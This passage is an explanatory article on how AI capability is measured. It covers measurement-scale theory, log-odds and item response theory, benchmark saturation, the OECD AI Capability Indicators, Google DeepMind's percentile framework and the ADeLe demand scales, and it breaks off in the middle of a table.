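# Scales and units for measuring AI capability, and whether capabilities should be limited

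## What a scale needs, and why test scores fall short

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, capability means what a system can do, such as answer exam questions, write software or prove theorems. Developers and researchers compare systems mostly by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, or items, with a rule for marking them. The usual score is the percentage of items a system gets right. Benchmarks have no common unit, so 70% on one may indicate far more or far less capability than 70% on another. A benchmark also stops being informative once the leading systems solve nearly all of it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, warned that progress in 2025 was outpacing the evaluations meant to track it.

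Researchers have therefore proposed other scales, with units based on human working time, the spread of ability in the world's population, contests between models, or errors in predicting text. The choice of scale also matters for policy, because some people want AI developers to stay below a set level of capability, and such a rule needs a scale to define that level.

### Two scores and what follows from them

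Suppose system A scores 40% and system B scores 60% on a test of 100 items. B solved 20 more items than A, or 1.5 times as many, but that doesn't mean B is 1.5 times as capable. If the test's author added 100 easy items that both systems solve, the scores would become 70% and 80%. The gap would shrink from 20 points to 10, and B would have solved only 1.14 times as many items as A, even though neither system had changed.

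Vaintrob, in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, makes this complaint about real benchmarks. Most are loose collections of tasks, and whoever chooses the tasks decides, often on no clear principle, which ranges of ability earn many points and which earn few. The mix of tasks can even change which of two systems scores higher. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems in tiers of difficulty, and Vaintrob noted that one Gemini 3 model solved about 40% of the lower tiers and 20% of the top tier, while a sibling model solved about 60% and 5%. If half the problems come from the top tier, the second model scores higher, 32.5% to 30%. If three quarters do, the first scores higher, 25% to about 19%.

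The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from the psychologist Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) replied to a British committee that had failed, after seven years, to agree on whether human sensation can be measured. Stevens proposed counting any consistent rule for assigning numbers as measurement. He then distinguished four types of scale by how far the numbers can be changed and still leave them usable. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) sorts measurements of AI into the same four types.

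| Scale | Permitted change | What survives the change | Stevens's example | Perrier's example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Exchange labels one for one | Same or different | Football players' numbers | Type of architecture |
| Ordinal | Anything that keeps the order | More or less | Hardness of minerals | Rank on a leaderboard |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | Equal differences | Celsius and Fahrenheit | A hypothetical ability score from a statistical model |
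| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | "Twice as much" | Length, weight | Training time, energy use |

Temperature illustrates the last two rows. The steps from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius are equal, and they stay equal in Fahrenheit (50, 68, 86). But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. The ratio between the two is 1.36 in Fahrenheit, and on the Kelvin scale, which has a true zero, 20°C is about 3.5% hotter than 10°C.

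Test scores, read as measures of ability, are ordinal. Stevens classified intelligence scales that way in 1946, and *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a 1959 table that lists raw scores as ordinal and standard scores as interval, with a question mark. Averaging assumes equal steps, so averaging ordinal numbers is strictly improper, but Stevens granted the practice a "pragmatic sanction" because it so often leads to something useful. Statisticians have attacked Stevens's whole typology. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson objected that designers of statistical software were letting it guide them despite old criticisms and decades of work in data analysis. Whichever calculations analysts may run, test scores don't support a claim about ability if replacing them with other numbers in the same order would reverse the claim.

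### How "speeding up" turns into "slowing down"

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a system that solves 25% of items has odds of 1 to 3. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is zero at 50%, negative below and positive above, and has no bound in either direction. Converting percentages to log-odds doesn't change how systems rank. A hypothetical company's models score 2%, 10% and 25% in successive years.

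| Model | Score | Gain in points | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2% | | −3.89 | |
| Year 2 | 10% | 8 | −2.20 | 1.69 |
| Year 3 | 25% | 15 | −1.10 | 1.10 |

The pace of progress almost doubled in percentage points but fell by about a third in log-odds. Near the top of a test the pattern reverses, so progress from 75% to 90% to 98% slows down in points but speeds up in log-odds. A claim that progress is accelerating therefore needs a reason for preferring one scale to the other, and the scores alone do not provide one. Averages also depend on the scale. A system that scores 50% on one test and 99% on another averages 74.5%, just behind a system that scores 75% on both. Averaging the log-odds instead puts the first system far ahead, 2.30 to 1.10.

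Psychometrics, the study of mental tests, offers a reason. Its item response theory explains success by the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the item, and infers both from the answers of a population of test-takers, as *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) recounts. The simplest version, which Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, apply to language models, uses only the difference between ability *a* and difficulty *d*:

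P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

This is the logistic curve, an S-shape that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of solving an item is 50%. Each unit of ability adds one unit of log-odds, so a system one unit above an item's difficulty solves it 73% of the time, and a system two units above solves it 88% of the time.

If the 100 items of the first test were all equally difficult, A's 40% would place it 0.41 units below them and B's 60% would place it 0.41 above, a distance of 0.81. The model then predicts results on tests that neither system has taken. On items one unit harder, A should score 20% and B 36%. On items three units easier, they should score 93% and 97%. The gap in points goes from 20 to 16 to 4, but B's odds of success stay 2.25 times A's throughout. So a difference of 0.81 means the same thing on every item, unlike a difference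 in percentages. This is still only an interval scale, because adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would not change the predictions, so "twice the ability" has no meaning on it. The steps are also equal only as long as real items follow the curve. Some items separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply than others do, and on those items the same step of ability raises the log-odds of success more.

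### Why tests wear out

Tests can hardly distinguish models at the flat end of the curve. On items six units easier than the original ones, A would score 99.6% and B 99.8%, a difference of one item in a test of 500, even though B's lead in ability is as large as before. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, makes the general point that a benchmark can compare models only in the middle of its range, and that models now pass through the middle quickly.

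Researchers call the end of this process saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the leading models are statistically tied and close to the highest score it seems to allow. A tie far below that ceiling is called stagnation, and better models may still break it. A benchmark isn't necessarily saturated when models reach the human score, since models above that score can still differ from one another. For 60 text benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues compared the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with its margin of error. Saturation was high or very high on 29 of them, which on the paper's index means a gap smaller than about 0.6 standard errors. Larger tests were less saturated. Keeping test questions secret made no visible difference, though only four of the benchmarks did so.

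The figure of 29 is uncertain because it depends on how the team counted test items. To stop very large tests from dominating, the team used the square root of each test's item count, so a test of 10,000 items was treated as if it had 100. This widens the margin of error. With the full number of items, fewer benchmarks would be classed as saturated, and only 18% of the 60 would stay in the same band of the index. The ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated would change much less.

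Benchmarks stop separating the best systems partly because of how they are marked. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored published runs by AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step jobs on a computer. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, the top ten agents scored within 3.6 points of each other and no pair differed significantly, although 9% of the tasks remained unsolved by any of them. Results from ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests with open-ended scores, show that pass-or-fail marking is one cause. By contest score, its top ten agents fall into three distinguishable groups. When Dong and colleagues marked the same runs pass or fail against the median human contestant, all ten tied, even though nearly half of all runs had beaten the median contestant.

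Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's score did not solve the problem, because 89% of the earlier models then scored zero on every task. Giving credit for the margin above the human reference made the three groups distinguishable again. However, this method only works for tasks that yield a quantity, such as running time, and in a sample of 30 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Dong and colleagues found none whose tests compared a quantity with a threshold.

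When existing tasks become too easy, someone has to write harder ones. An item is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the systems being tested, because the logistic curve is steepest there. Its slope is 0.25 where the chance of success is 50%, but only 0.01 where it is 99%. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses this to argue on economic grounds that, as the best systems improve, only a small group of experts can write and check informative items, and the cost of replacing used-up items rises at an accelerating rate. The accelerating cost is an assumption of the paper's model, and its data on expert labour come from micro1, a company in that market. Still, the history of mathematics benchmarks fits the general direction. Marro and colleagues trace it from school arithmetic through competition problems to research questions that take experts days,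 within about five years.

### Where units come from

Hard items alone do not provide a unit. One way to get a unit is to compare each test-taker with a population, as IQ tests do. Psychologists set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, and a score has meaning only relative to the people in the reference sample. The alternative is a described standard that does not depend on who else takes the test, such as how many two-digit numbers a person can keep in memory. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue that both approaches have drawbacks. Populations are rarely representative, and a population of AI models changes from month to month. Described standards are stable but cannot be compared across domains. For example, there is no way to convert remembered numbers into levels of insight into one's own thinking.

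Physical units began as conventions too. Makers of thermometers took the freezing and boiling of water, which anyone could reproduce, and divided the range between them into equal steps of a liquid's expansion. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so thermometers using them gave different readings between those two points. Scientists spent a long time using instruments and theory to improve each other before temperature meant more than the behaviour of a liquid in a tube.

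Horsepower began as a comparison with real horses. *100,000,000 CROWPOWER and no horses on the moon* quotes Thomas Savery, who in 1702 described a steam engine by the number of horses it would replace. James Watt later defined one horsepower as 33,000 foot-pounds per minute, where a foot-pound is the work of raising one pound by one foot. After that, the unit no longer depended on horses, so an engine can be rated at 1,000 horsepower even though no horse has ever been that powerful. In *Unbridled mental power*, Hernández-Orallo (2019) compared AI's relation to human thought with the engine's relation to the horse. Human performance would then fix the unit, and the scale could extend beyond human performance.

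### The objection that capability has no good axis

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, an essay written for the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI has no capability scale on which every unit is the same amount of "better". Claims that AI is improving exponentially, or has hit a wall, need such a scale. For a test score to measure amounts of capability, the score must track whatever the test measures, and whatever the test measures must track what people care about. Loose relationships are enough for claims about order, but claims about amounts need both relationships to be nearly lawlike. Sprint times meet this standard, since someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is roughly half as fast as a professional. Running speed also correlates with being good at football, but a player who runs 10% faster is not a 10% better footballer.

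The logistic scale has the same problem. Its equal steps come from the assumed curve, and another S-shaped curve might fit the same answers but space the systems differently. Lewis considers it a bigger problem that even a perfect scale for answering mathematics questions would not be a scale for mathematics.

In reply, Romero and colleagues call it a fairy tale that scales derive from some ground truth. They point out that people agreed on units of length and temperature by choosing familiar reference points, and they see nothing in principle against doing the same for cognitive abilities. On this view, people can agree on a scale before they have a theory that justifies it.

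Of these precedents, the thermometer is much closer to AI. Watt already had weights and distances that anyone could measure and add, so convention had to settle only the size of the unit. Thermometer makers also had to stipulate equal steps. Lewis accepts that AI measurement might develop as temperature measurement did, but doubts it will soon. Thermometry had outside reference points, and its instruments roughly agreed. Measures of AI progress show differently shaped trends, with one rising in a straight line where another curves upward, and test-makers keep adjusting their tests to distinguish between the models they want to compare. The reply is therefore half right. Convention can supply a usable unit for a stated quantity, such as the odds of success on items of a stated kind, but it cannot make that quantity equal to capability in general, as claims about the overall speed of AI progress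 usually need it to be.

Perrier's programme for a measurement theory of AI sets out what a stronger justification would require. It starts from an observable relation, "system A is at least as capable as system B on these tasks". Numbers can represent the order if the relation holds in at least one direction for every pair of systems, and if A is at least as capable as C whenever A is at least as capable as B and B is at least as capable as C. Equal intervals require more, such as regular trade-offs between two attributes that jointly produce a result. Even a single ranking may not exist, because each of two systems may do better on some tasks, as the Gemini pair did. Perrier suggests partial or multi-dimensional orderings for such cases. The paper outlines a research programme and does not construct a scale of capability.

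### Above the best human

Current tests depend on people at almost every stage, and Marro and colleagues describe what happens when AI systems surpass them. People can no longer reliably write questions that are hard enough, and they can't tell a hard question from a badly posed one. They also can't mark the answers, because checking all of a 50-page proof may be beyond anyone available. They can still do part of the marking, since someone who can't certify a whole proof can often judge whether one alleged error is real. But an answer that survives every such challenge may still be wrong.

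Proof-checking software helps mark answers but does not help measure the difficulty of the problems. Hernández-Orallo (2026) observes in *Artificiality's First Exam* that an item's difficulty cannot be inferred from a population of test-takers if none of them has solved it. In terms of the logistic curve, universal failure fits any difficulty from somewhat above the best system's ability to infinity. Familiar units such as "a problem that one person in a thousand can solve" and "a job that takes an expert a day" also stop applying when nobody can do the task. The scale then has to continue by extrapolation or on some other basis.

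People also use the word "limit" for three different things when they discuss the upper end of a scale. A test ceiling is the point above which a test can no longer distinguish between better systems. A natural maximum is the best performance possible for any system. In noughts and crosses, for example, perfect play guarantees at least a draw, and no system, however intelligent, can do better than a draw against a perfect opponent. A cap is a limit that developers or governments impose on a capability or on what produces it. Scores stuck at 99% are a sign of a test ceiling, but they are not evidence that the systems have reached a natural maximum or that anyone has capped their capabilities.

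Enforcing a cap also requires a test that can still distinguish between systems near the cap. Suppose a regulator banned any system more than one unit of ability above B, and enforced the ban with the 500 easy items on which B scores 99.8%. A system exactly at the limit would score 99.94%, so on average it would get less than one more item right than B does.

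## Scales that end at human performance: the OECD indicators and Google DeepMind's framework

Two recent frameworks rate AI on scales that use human abilities to define both the top level and the levels below it. In June 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, published the AI Capability Indicators, a set of nine scales. They cover language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence, which combines the other abilities so that a robot can act on its own.

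Each OECD scale has five levels. Level 1 describes problems that AI solved long ago, and a system at level 5 can reproduce every aspect of the corresponding human ability. The levels in between differ in the kinds of things a system can do, such as understanding a problem put in everyday language. Gains in speed or accuracy don't raise a system's level, so the OECD put planning programs at level 2 for problem solving even though they are superhuman at logistics.

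A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts worked on the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them in late 2024. Ideally, people and AI systems would take the same formal tests, but many areas have none, so the experts used whatever evidence they could find, including competitions and studies of single systems. They filled the gaps with their own judgement. The OECD's chapter on the scales shows that these gaps vary a lot. The vision team sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600 and rated 32 component skills using the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT 4o's answers. For manipulation, the author found 11 benchmark tasks but nothing that fully covered levels 4 or 5, and creativity had no comprehensive benchmark.

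### The language scale, level by level

The language scale combines six strands: meaning, modes (such as text and speech), number of languages, knowledge, reasoning and learning.

| Level | Meaning, modes and languages | Knowledge, reasoning and learning | Typical task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches keywords, in text only and in one language | No world knowledge or reasoning; follows rules that people wrote | Keyword search |
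| 2 | Produces grammatical sentences; two modes, in the languages with most data | Knowledge from one collection of texts; basic problem solving; may need a major redesign to improve | Analysing sentence structure |
| 3 | Reliably gets the meaning right; most modes and a variety of languages | Knowledge from many collections; some logic and social reasoning; improves through further training | Scoring essays, classifying texts |
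| 4 | Interprets context; all modes and a very diverse set of languages, some with little data | Knowledge on the scale of the web; analyses complex subjects; learns continuously | Dialogue |
| 5 | Captures style, tone and humour; learns any language on the fly from little data | Up-to-the-minute knowledge and critical thinking; learns throughout its life | Describing videos, reasoning about real-world input |

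Each level covers several aspects of a capability, so a system rarely fits one level exactly. The OECD's experts placed large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on the threshold between levels 2 and 3. The models had most of the features of level 3, but their analytical reasoning was weak, they made up facts and they could not keep learning. They received a 3 because, under the rule in the OECD's overview, a system only has to show most aspects of a level reliably. Under the stricter rule in the methods chapter, a system must show all aspects of the capability up to its level, and the same models would have received a 2.

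The upper levels don't describe any actual person either, because they combine human abilities with some that no individual has, such as having knowledge on the scale of the web or picking up any language on the fly. The OECD acknowledges that some of its scales compare AI with average people and others with experts.

### The ratings, and why they have no average

The latest ratings in the indicators' published chapters describe AI as of November 2024. The OECD rated AI 3 for language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory, and 2 for social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation; and robotic intelligence. These ratings are now two years old and leave out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which the OECD's *From PISA to AI* deferred to an update planned for early 2026.

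No single system had this profile, because each rating is that of the best system of any type. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, received the 3 for creativity, while language models were typically rated 2. On problem solving, language models were rated 1 and older rule-based software 2.

The nine ratings average 2.4, but this average isn't meaningful because the OECD ordered the levels by difficulty without fixing the distances between them. The OECD says every rating came out at 2 or 3 because it put the steps AI had already taken at the bottom of each scale and the remaining steps at the top. Dividing the remaining steps more finely would have produced different numbers for the same systems. The levels also don't match across scales. AI stops making up facts at level 5 of the knowledge scale, but the related ability to evaluate its own knowledge critically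 appears at level 3 of the metacognition scale.

Averaging levels across domains can rank systems differently depending on how the levels are numbered. Suppose system X is at level 3 in both language and vision, while system Y is at level 2 in language and level 5 in vision. Y has the higher average, 3.5 to 3. Now renumber the five levels as 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8, which is permitted because it keeps their order. X now averages 6 and Y averages 5. The level descriptions provide no basis for preferring either numbering. The only comparisons that hold under both are that X is ahead in language and Y is ahead in vision.

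The OECD itself seems to do this kind of arithmetic. In May 2026 it published an index of the gap between what AI can do and what each occupation requires (OECD, 2026). The gap is 0.8 for office and administrative support and 6.4 for community and social service, according to Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*. An average gap on a five-level scale can't exceed 4, so the index presumably adds up gaps across the nine scales, and Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* calls it a total. If so, an occupation where AI falls three levels short in one domain gets the same score as one where it falls one level short in each of three domains.

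A total of zero is still valid, because it means that AI reaches the required level in every domain, and that depends only on the order of the levels. Billing clerks and data entry keyers score at or near zero. But renumbering the levels could reverse the ranking of legal occupations, at 5.8, and community and social service occupations. The OECD cautions that the index measures potential exposure and does not predict job losses.

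### A place among human results

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, compares systems with people more directly. In 2023 its researchers proposed "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches the full range of human cognitive abilities). *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the framework as separating how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can handle, and grading autonomy separately. The performance levels were emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman, and they referred to percentiles of human performance. The OECD quotes the definition of a superhuman system as one that "outperforms 100% of humans". The framework included requirements for future benchmarks but no tests that anyone could run.

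*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Google DeepMind would now measure that progress. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

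The procedure has three steps:

1. Evaluators give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be secret, so that the system can't have met them in training, and an independent party should audit them.
2. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions.
3. For each faculty, evaluators calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms.

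The result is a profile of ten percentiles. According to the paper, a system above the median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real-world settings, and a system at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. Both standards are higher than they sound. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. Human abilities are correlated, so the true share is larger, but most people would still fall below the median in at least one.

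The framework is so far only a plan, and the profiles in the paper are hypothetical. There are few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build evaluations. Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including their built-in tools, but a test of historical knowledge measures only the ability to search if the system can use the internet. They ask that human participants at least get the same tools.

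The percentile also depends on who is in the sample, so the same system would rank lower among university graduates than among all adults. Romero and colleagues cite reviews of earlier comparisons between people and AI. Those reviews found small samples made up of whoever was available, and cases where people and models had answered different sets of questions. The Google DeepMind protocol would avoid both faults.

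### Where percentiles run out

A percentile gives a rank, so equal steps in ability don't produce equal steps in percentile. The table shows how systems at different distances above the human median would compare with 1,000 randomly chosen people if human ability in some faculty follows a bell curve.

| Distance above the median, in standard deviations | Share of people the system outperforms | People in the sample expected to beat it |
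|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 500 |
| 1 | 84% | 159 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 23 |
| 3 | 99.87% | About 1 |
| 4 | 99.997% | 0.03 |
| 8 | Practically 100% | 0 |

The systems at 4 and 8 standard deviations would almost certainly beat everyone in the sample, so both would score 100%, even though the second is twice as far above the median. Further improvement could not raise either score.

A system that outperforms everyone in a sample may not outperform everyone in the population. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen people outperforms it, up to about 0.3% of the population may still be able to, at the 95% confidence level. In a country with 50 million adults, that is 150,000 people, who could well include the leading specialists. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. One extraordinary participant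 can raise the maximum substantially while hardly changing the median.

Percentiles don't distinguish between systems that outperform the best human, but evaluators could keep the original scores as well. Burnell and colleagues suggest calculating these scores with item response theory. Two such systems would then get different ability estimates, as long as the tests contained items hard enough to separate them. This would make Google DeepMind's scale fairly easy to extend. The OECD's would be harder to extend because its top level describes human ability and has no underlying score.

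### Whether a scale should have a top

Officials who plan schools or job programmes mostly need to know which human work AI can do, and a scale that ends at human performance is enough for that. For example, the OECD tentatively judges that a teacher needs level 5 in language and social interaction and level 4 in problem solving to adapt lessons to students' different needs. AI's 2024 ratings in these areas were 3, 2 and 2. Once AI reaches the required levels, further improvement doesn't change the comparison. The OECD adds that human abilities are relatively fixed, so the scale can stay the same while AI improves.

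This argument applies to whether a system can do a job at all, but employers also care how fast it does the job. Burnell and colleagues observe that a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. The two systems could be at the same level on the OECD's scales.

A closed scale is much worse for assessing risk. One system might be slightly better than the best human at finding security flaws in software, while another might find a thousand times as many. Both would outperform 100% of humans, so a government could not use the scale to allow the first and ban the second. Some abilities have no human distribution at all. Burnell and colleagues mention lidar perception, which senses distance with laser light. The OECD says future versions of its scales may include abilities beyond human scope, so it doesn't regard level 5 as a permanent end point.

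Another argument for giving a scale a top is that some skills have a natural maximum. This maximum is known for noughts and crosses and for draughts (checkers). In 2007 a team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer proved that draughts ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. Two perfect players may still differ, however, in how often they beat weaker ones.

Calibration, which is only one part of forecasting, has a natural maximum. Forecasters are perfectly calibrated if the events to which they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. But in a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, even though the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

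The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, averages the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower scores are better. The constant forecast scores 0.21. To score zero, a forecaster would have to predict rain or no rain correctly and with complete certainty every day. How close any forecaster could come to that depends on how predictable the weather is.

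| Capability | Natural maximum | Does anyone know it? |
|---|---|---|
| Playing draughts | A draw against a perfect opponent | Yes |
| Calibrating forecasts | Stated chances match how often events happen | Yes |
| Playing chess | Perfect play, which exists because the game is finite | No |
| Predicting text | The lowest possible error, which is above zero because writers are partly unpredictable | No |
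| Doing scientific research | Possibly none | No |

A natural maximum justifies ending a scale only at that maximum, which may be far above the best human result, and only if someone knows what the maximum is. Officials need the scale to mark human performance, but it can continue above that mark, just as a medical thermometer can mark normal body temperature and still measure a fever. Defining the levels above the mark is difficult in practice, because experts who derive their levels from human abilities have nothing to derive the higher ones from.

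## The world's population as the unit: the ADeLe scales

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", rates test items on 18 scales by what they demand, so that evaluators can find out how demanding an item an AI system can handle. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues presented it in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*, 2026). They meant each level to correspond roughly to the share of humanity that could succeed at it, with about a tenth as many people succeeding at each step up. Romero and colleagues, some of whom also worked on ADeLe, tried to measure this correspondence. If they succeeded, a level in logical reasoning would mean the same thing regardless of which benchmark the items came from or which other AI systems existed.

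### How an item gets its levels

Eleven of the scales cover general abilities, such as attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and modelling other people's minds. Five cover knowledge of the natural, social, formal and applied sciences and of everyday life. The last two, volume and atypicality, cover things that make an item harder without requiring more ability. Volume is the time a competent person would need to complete the item. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks, where a model could have memorised it. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a blind guess fails, which is 75% for a question with four options.

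Each of the 18 scales has a written rubric with levels from 0 to 5+ and three examples per level. The supplement that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues published with the paper contains them all. Parts of three rubrics, shortened, look like this:

| Level | Knowledge of natural sciences | Volume | Logical reasoning (example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Under 1 second | Name the capital of Austria |
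| 1 | Elementary school | 1 second to 1 minute | If today is Monday, what day is tomorrow? |
| 2 | Middle school | 1 to 10 minutes | All mammals are warm-blooded and all whales are mammals, so all whales are warm-blooded |
| 3 | High school | 10 to 100 minutes | Everyone in a red shirt is over 30, and no one over 30 likes ice cream. Can someone in a red shirt like it? |
| 4 | Undergraduate | 100 to 1,000 minutes | All A are B, some B are C, no C are D, all D are E. What follows about A and E? |
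| 5+ | Graduate or beyond | Over 1,000 minutes | The polygon problem described below |

The rubric for logical reasoning describes level 4 as "complex chains of logical deductions" and mentions "nested conditionals and multiple levels of negation" at level 5+. One of its examples for 5+ is a problem about a convex polygon with 2,019 corners, cut along every diagonal that connects a corner to the third corner after it. The solver has to find the smallest possible number of pieces.

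The same problem is an example in the rubric for spatial reasoning, but at level 1. Raters have to consider the least demanding way of solving an item, and this geometry problem apparently requires little picturing of shapes. It should get 0 on the rubrics for mind modelling and natural sciences. Its unguessability is close to 100% because it offers no options to choose from.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated each of 16,108 items on every rubric, producing 289,944 levels. To check these ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 50 items per scale, with three people rating each item, and then met to settle their larger disagreements. On an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement, the authors averaged 0.83 among themselves, and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 against their settled ratings. So GPT-4o and people apply the rubrics in much the same way, but their agreement is not evidence that the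 levels are evenly spaced.

### From answers to an ability profile

The items cover 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks, mostly from the 2024 proceedings of AI conferences. In a 2025 preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues gave them to 15 language models dating from January 2025 or earlier: six from OpenAI, five from Meta's Llama family and four small ones from DeepSeek. Accuracy ranged from 10% for Babbage-002, an old OpenAI model, to 84% for OpenAI's o1.

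To measure a model's knowledge of natural sciences, the team kept only the items on which no other demand was higher than the demand for that knowledge. For Llama 3.1 405B, this left 3,785 items. The team then calculated the share of items the model solved at each level, fitted a logistic curve to these shares and found the level at which the model had a 50% chance of solving an item. This level, 4.3, is the model's ability on the scale. Repeating the procedure for the other scales gives a profile of 18 abilities.

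Llama solved 62% of the 3,785 items. Copying the 699 items at level 5 five hundred times would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability of 4.3. ADeLe's results therefore depend much less on the mix of items than ordinary test scores do, which makes them easier to interpret. Unlike item response theory, ADeLe also needs no results from other models.

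A model's ability score still depends somewhat on the mix of items in the test. An item at level 5 in natural sciences and level 1 in everything else counts the same as an item at level 5 on all 18 scales, although the second is surely harder. A test with more items of the second kind would give the same model a lower ability score.

The profiles can explain results that look contradictory. GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, and OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, are both meant to test mathematical reasoning, but a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 90.5% of GSM8K and only 13.3% of the hard part of OlymMATH. The model's abilities were 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in forming abstractions. A typical GSM8K item has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, while the hard OlymMATH items have demands of around 4 and sometimes 5. Zhou and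 colleagues add that lowering the model's quantitative reasoning from 4.5 to 3 would hardly affect its GSM8K score, but lowering it to 1 would greatly reduce the score.

The ADeLe levels also provide a way to check whether benchmarks measure what their designers claim. A benchmark passed if it covered a wide range of levels on the intended scales and made low demands on all the others. None of the 20 benchmarks tested passed. For example, MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculations, mostly measured whether a model could find the relevant details in a long text. Larger models had more knowledge, while those trained to reason at length before answering were better at logic, working with quantities and, more surprisingly, understanding other people's minds.

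### Predicting results on new items

If the levels describe what makes an item hard, they should help predict whether a model will solve an item it has not yet attempted. Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict each model's successes from the 18 levels and unguessability. They compared it with two predictors that used the text of the question. One was another random forest, given an average of numerical codes for the words, and the other was a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained further for this purpose.

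The table gives two measures, averaged over the 15 models. Discrimination is the chance that an item the model solved received a higher predicted probability of success than an item it failed. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average accuracy for every item. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates.

| Predictor | Discrimination, familiar tasks | Discrimination, new tasks | Calibration error, familiar tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
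|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Further-trained Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Word codes | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

When the team held back entire benchmarks, discrimination with the ADeLe levels fell to 0.75, and it fell much more with the other two predictors. On new tasks, the ADeLe levels' advantage over Llama is small in discrimination and larger in calibration. It is still impressive, because Llama had the full text of every question and needed about 300 hours on a graphics processor to learn to predict each model. The random forest needed four seconds, not counting the work of rating the items.

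However, these results support only the order of the levels. A decision tree splits items by rules such as "logical reasoning at level 3 or above", so it could make the same splits and predictions if the levels were renumbered 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8. The ability estimates do depend on the spacing between levels, since changing level 5 to 8 would shift where the fitted curve crosses 50%.

### What share of humanity would succeed?

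The link to the world's population began with the knowledge scales, whose levels follow the stages of education. Using OECD statistics on how many people complete each stage, Zhou and colleagues judged that roughly one person in 10^(*l*−1) could solve an item at level *l*, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. They extended this rule of thumb to all 18 scales and left proper calibration to future work.

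Some of the rubrics break the rule. In the Sally–Anne task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This is an example of level 4 in mind modelling, so under the rule one person in 1,000 should get it right, but most children can by about the age of five. Level 2 of everyday knowledge covers what "most adults in a society" know, but under the rule one person in ten should know it.

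Romero and colleagues define the level directly by the share *p* of the world's population that would succeed:

L = −log_B(*p*)

The base B is the factor by which this share shrinks with each level. With B = 10, an item that everyone can solve is at level 0, one that 10% can solve is at level 1, and one that 1 person in 1,000 can solve is at level 3. To find *p* for real items, the team gathered human results from five sources.

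| Source | Who took the test | Items used |
|---|---|---|
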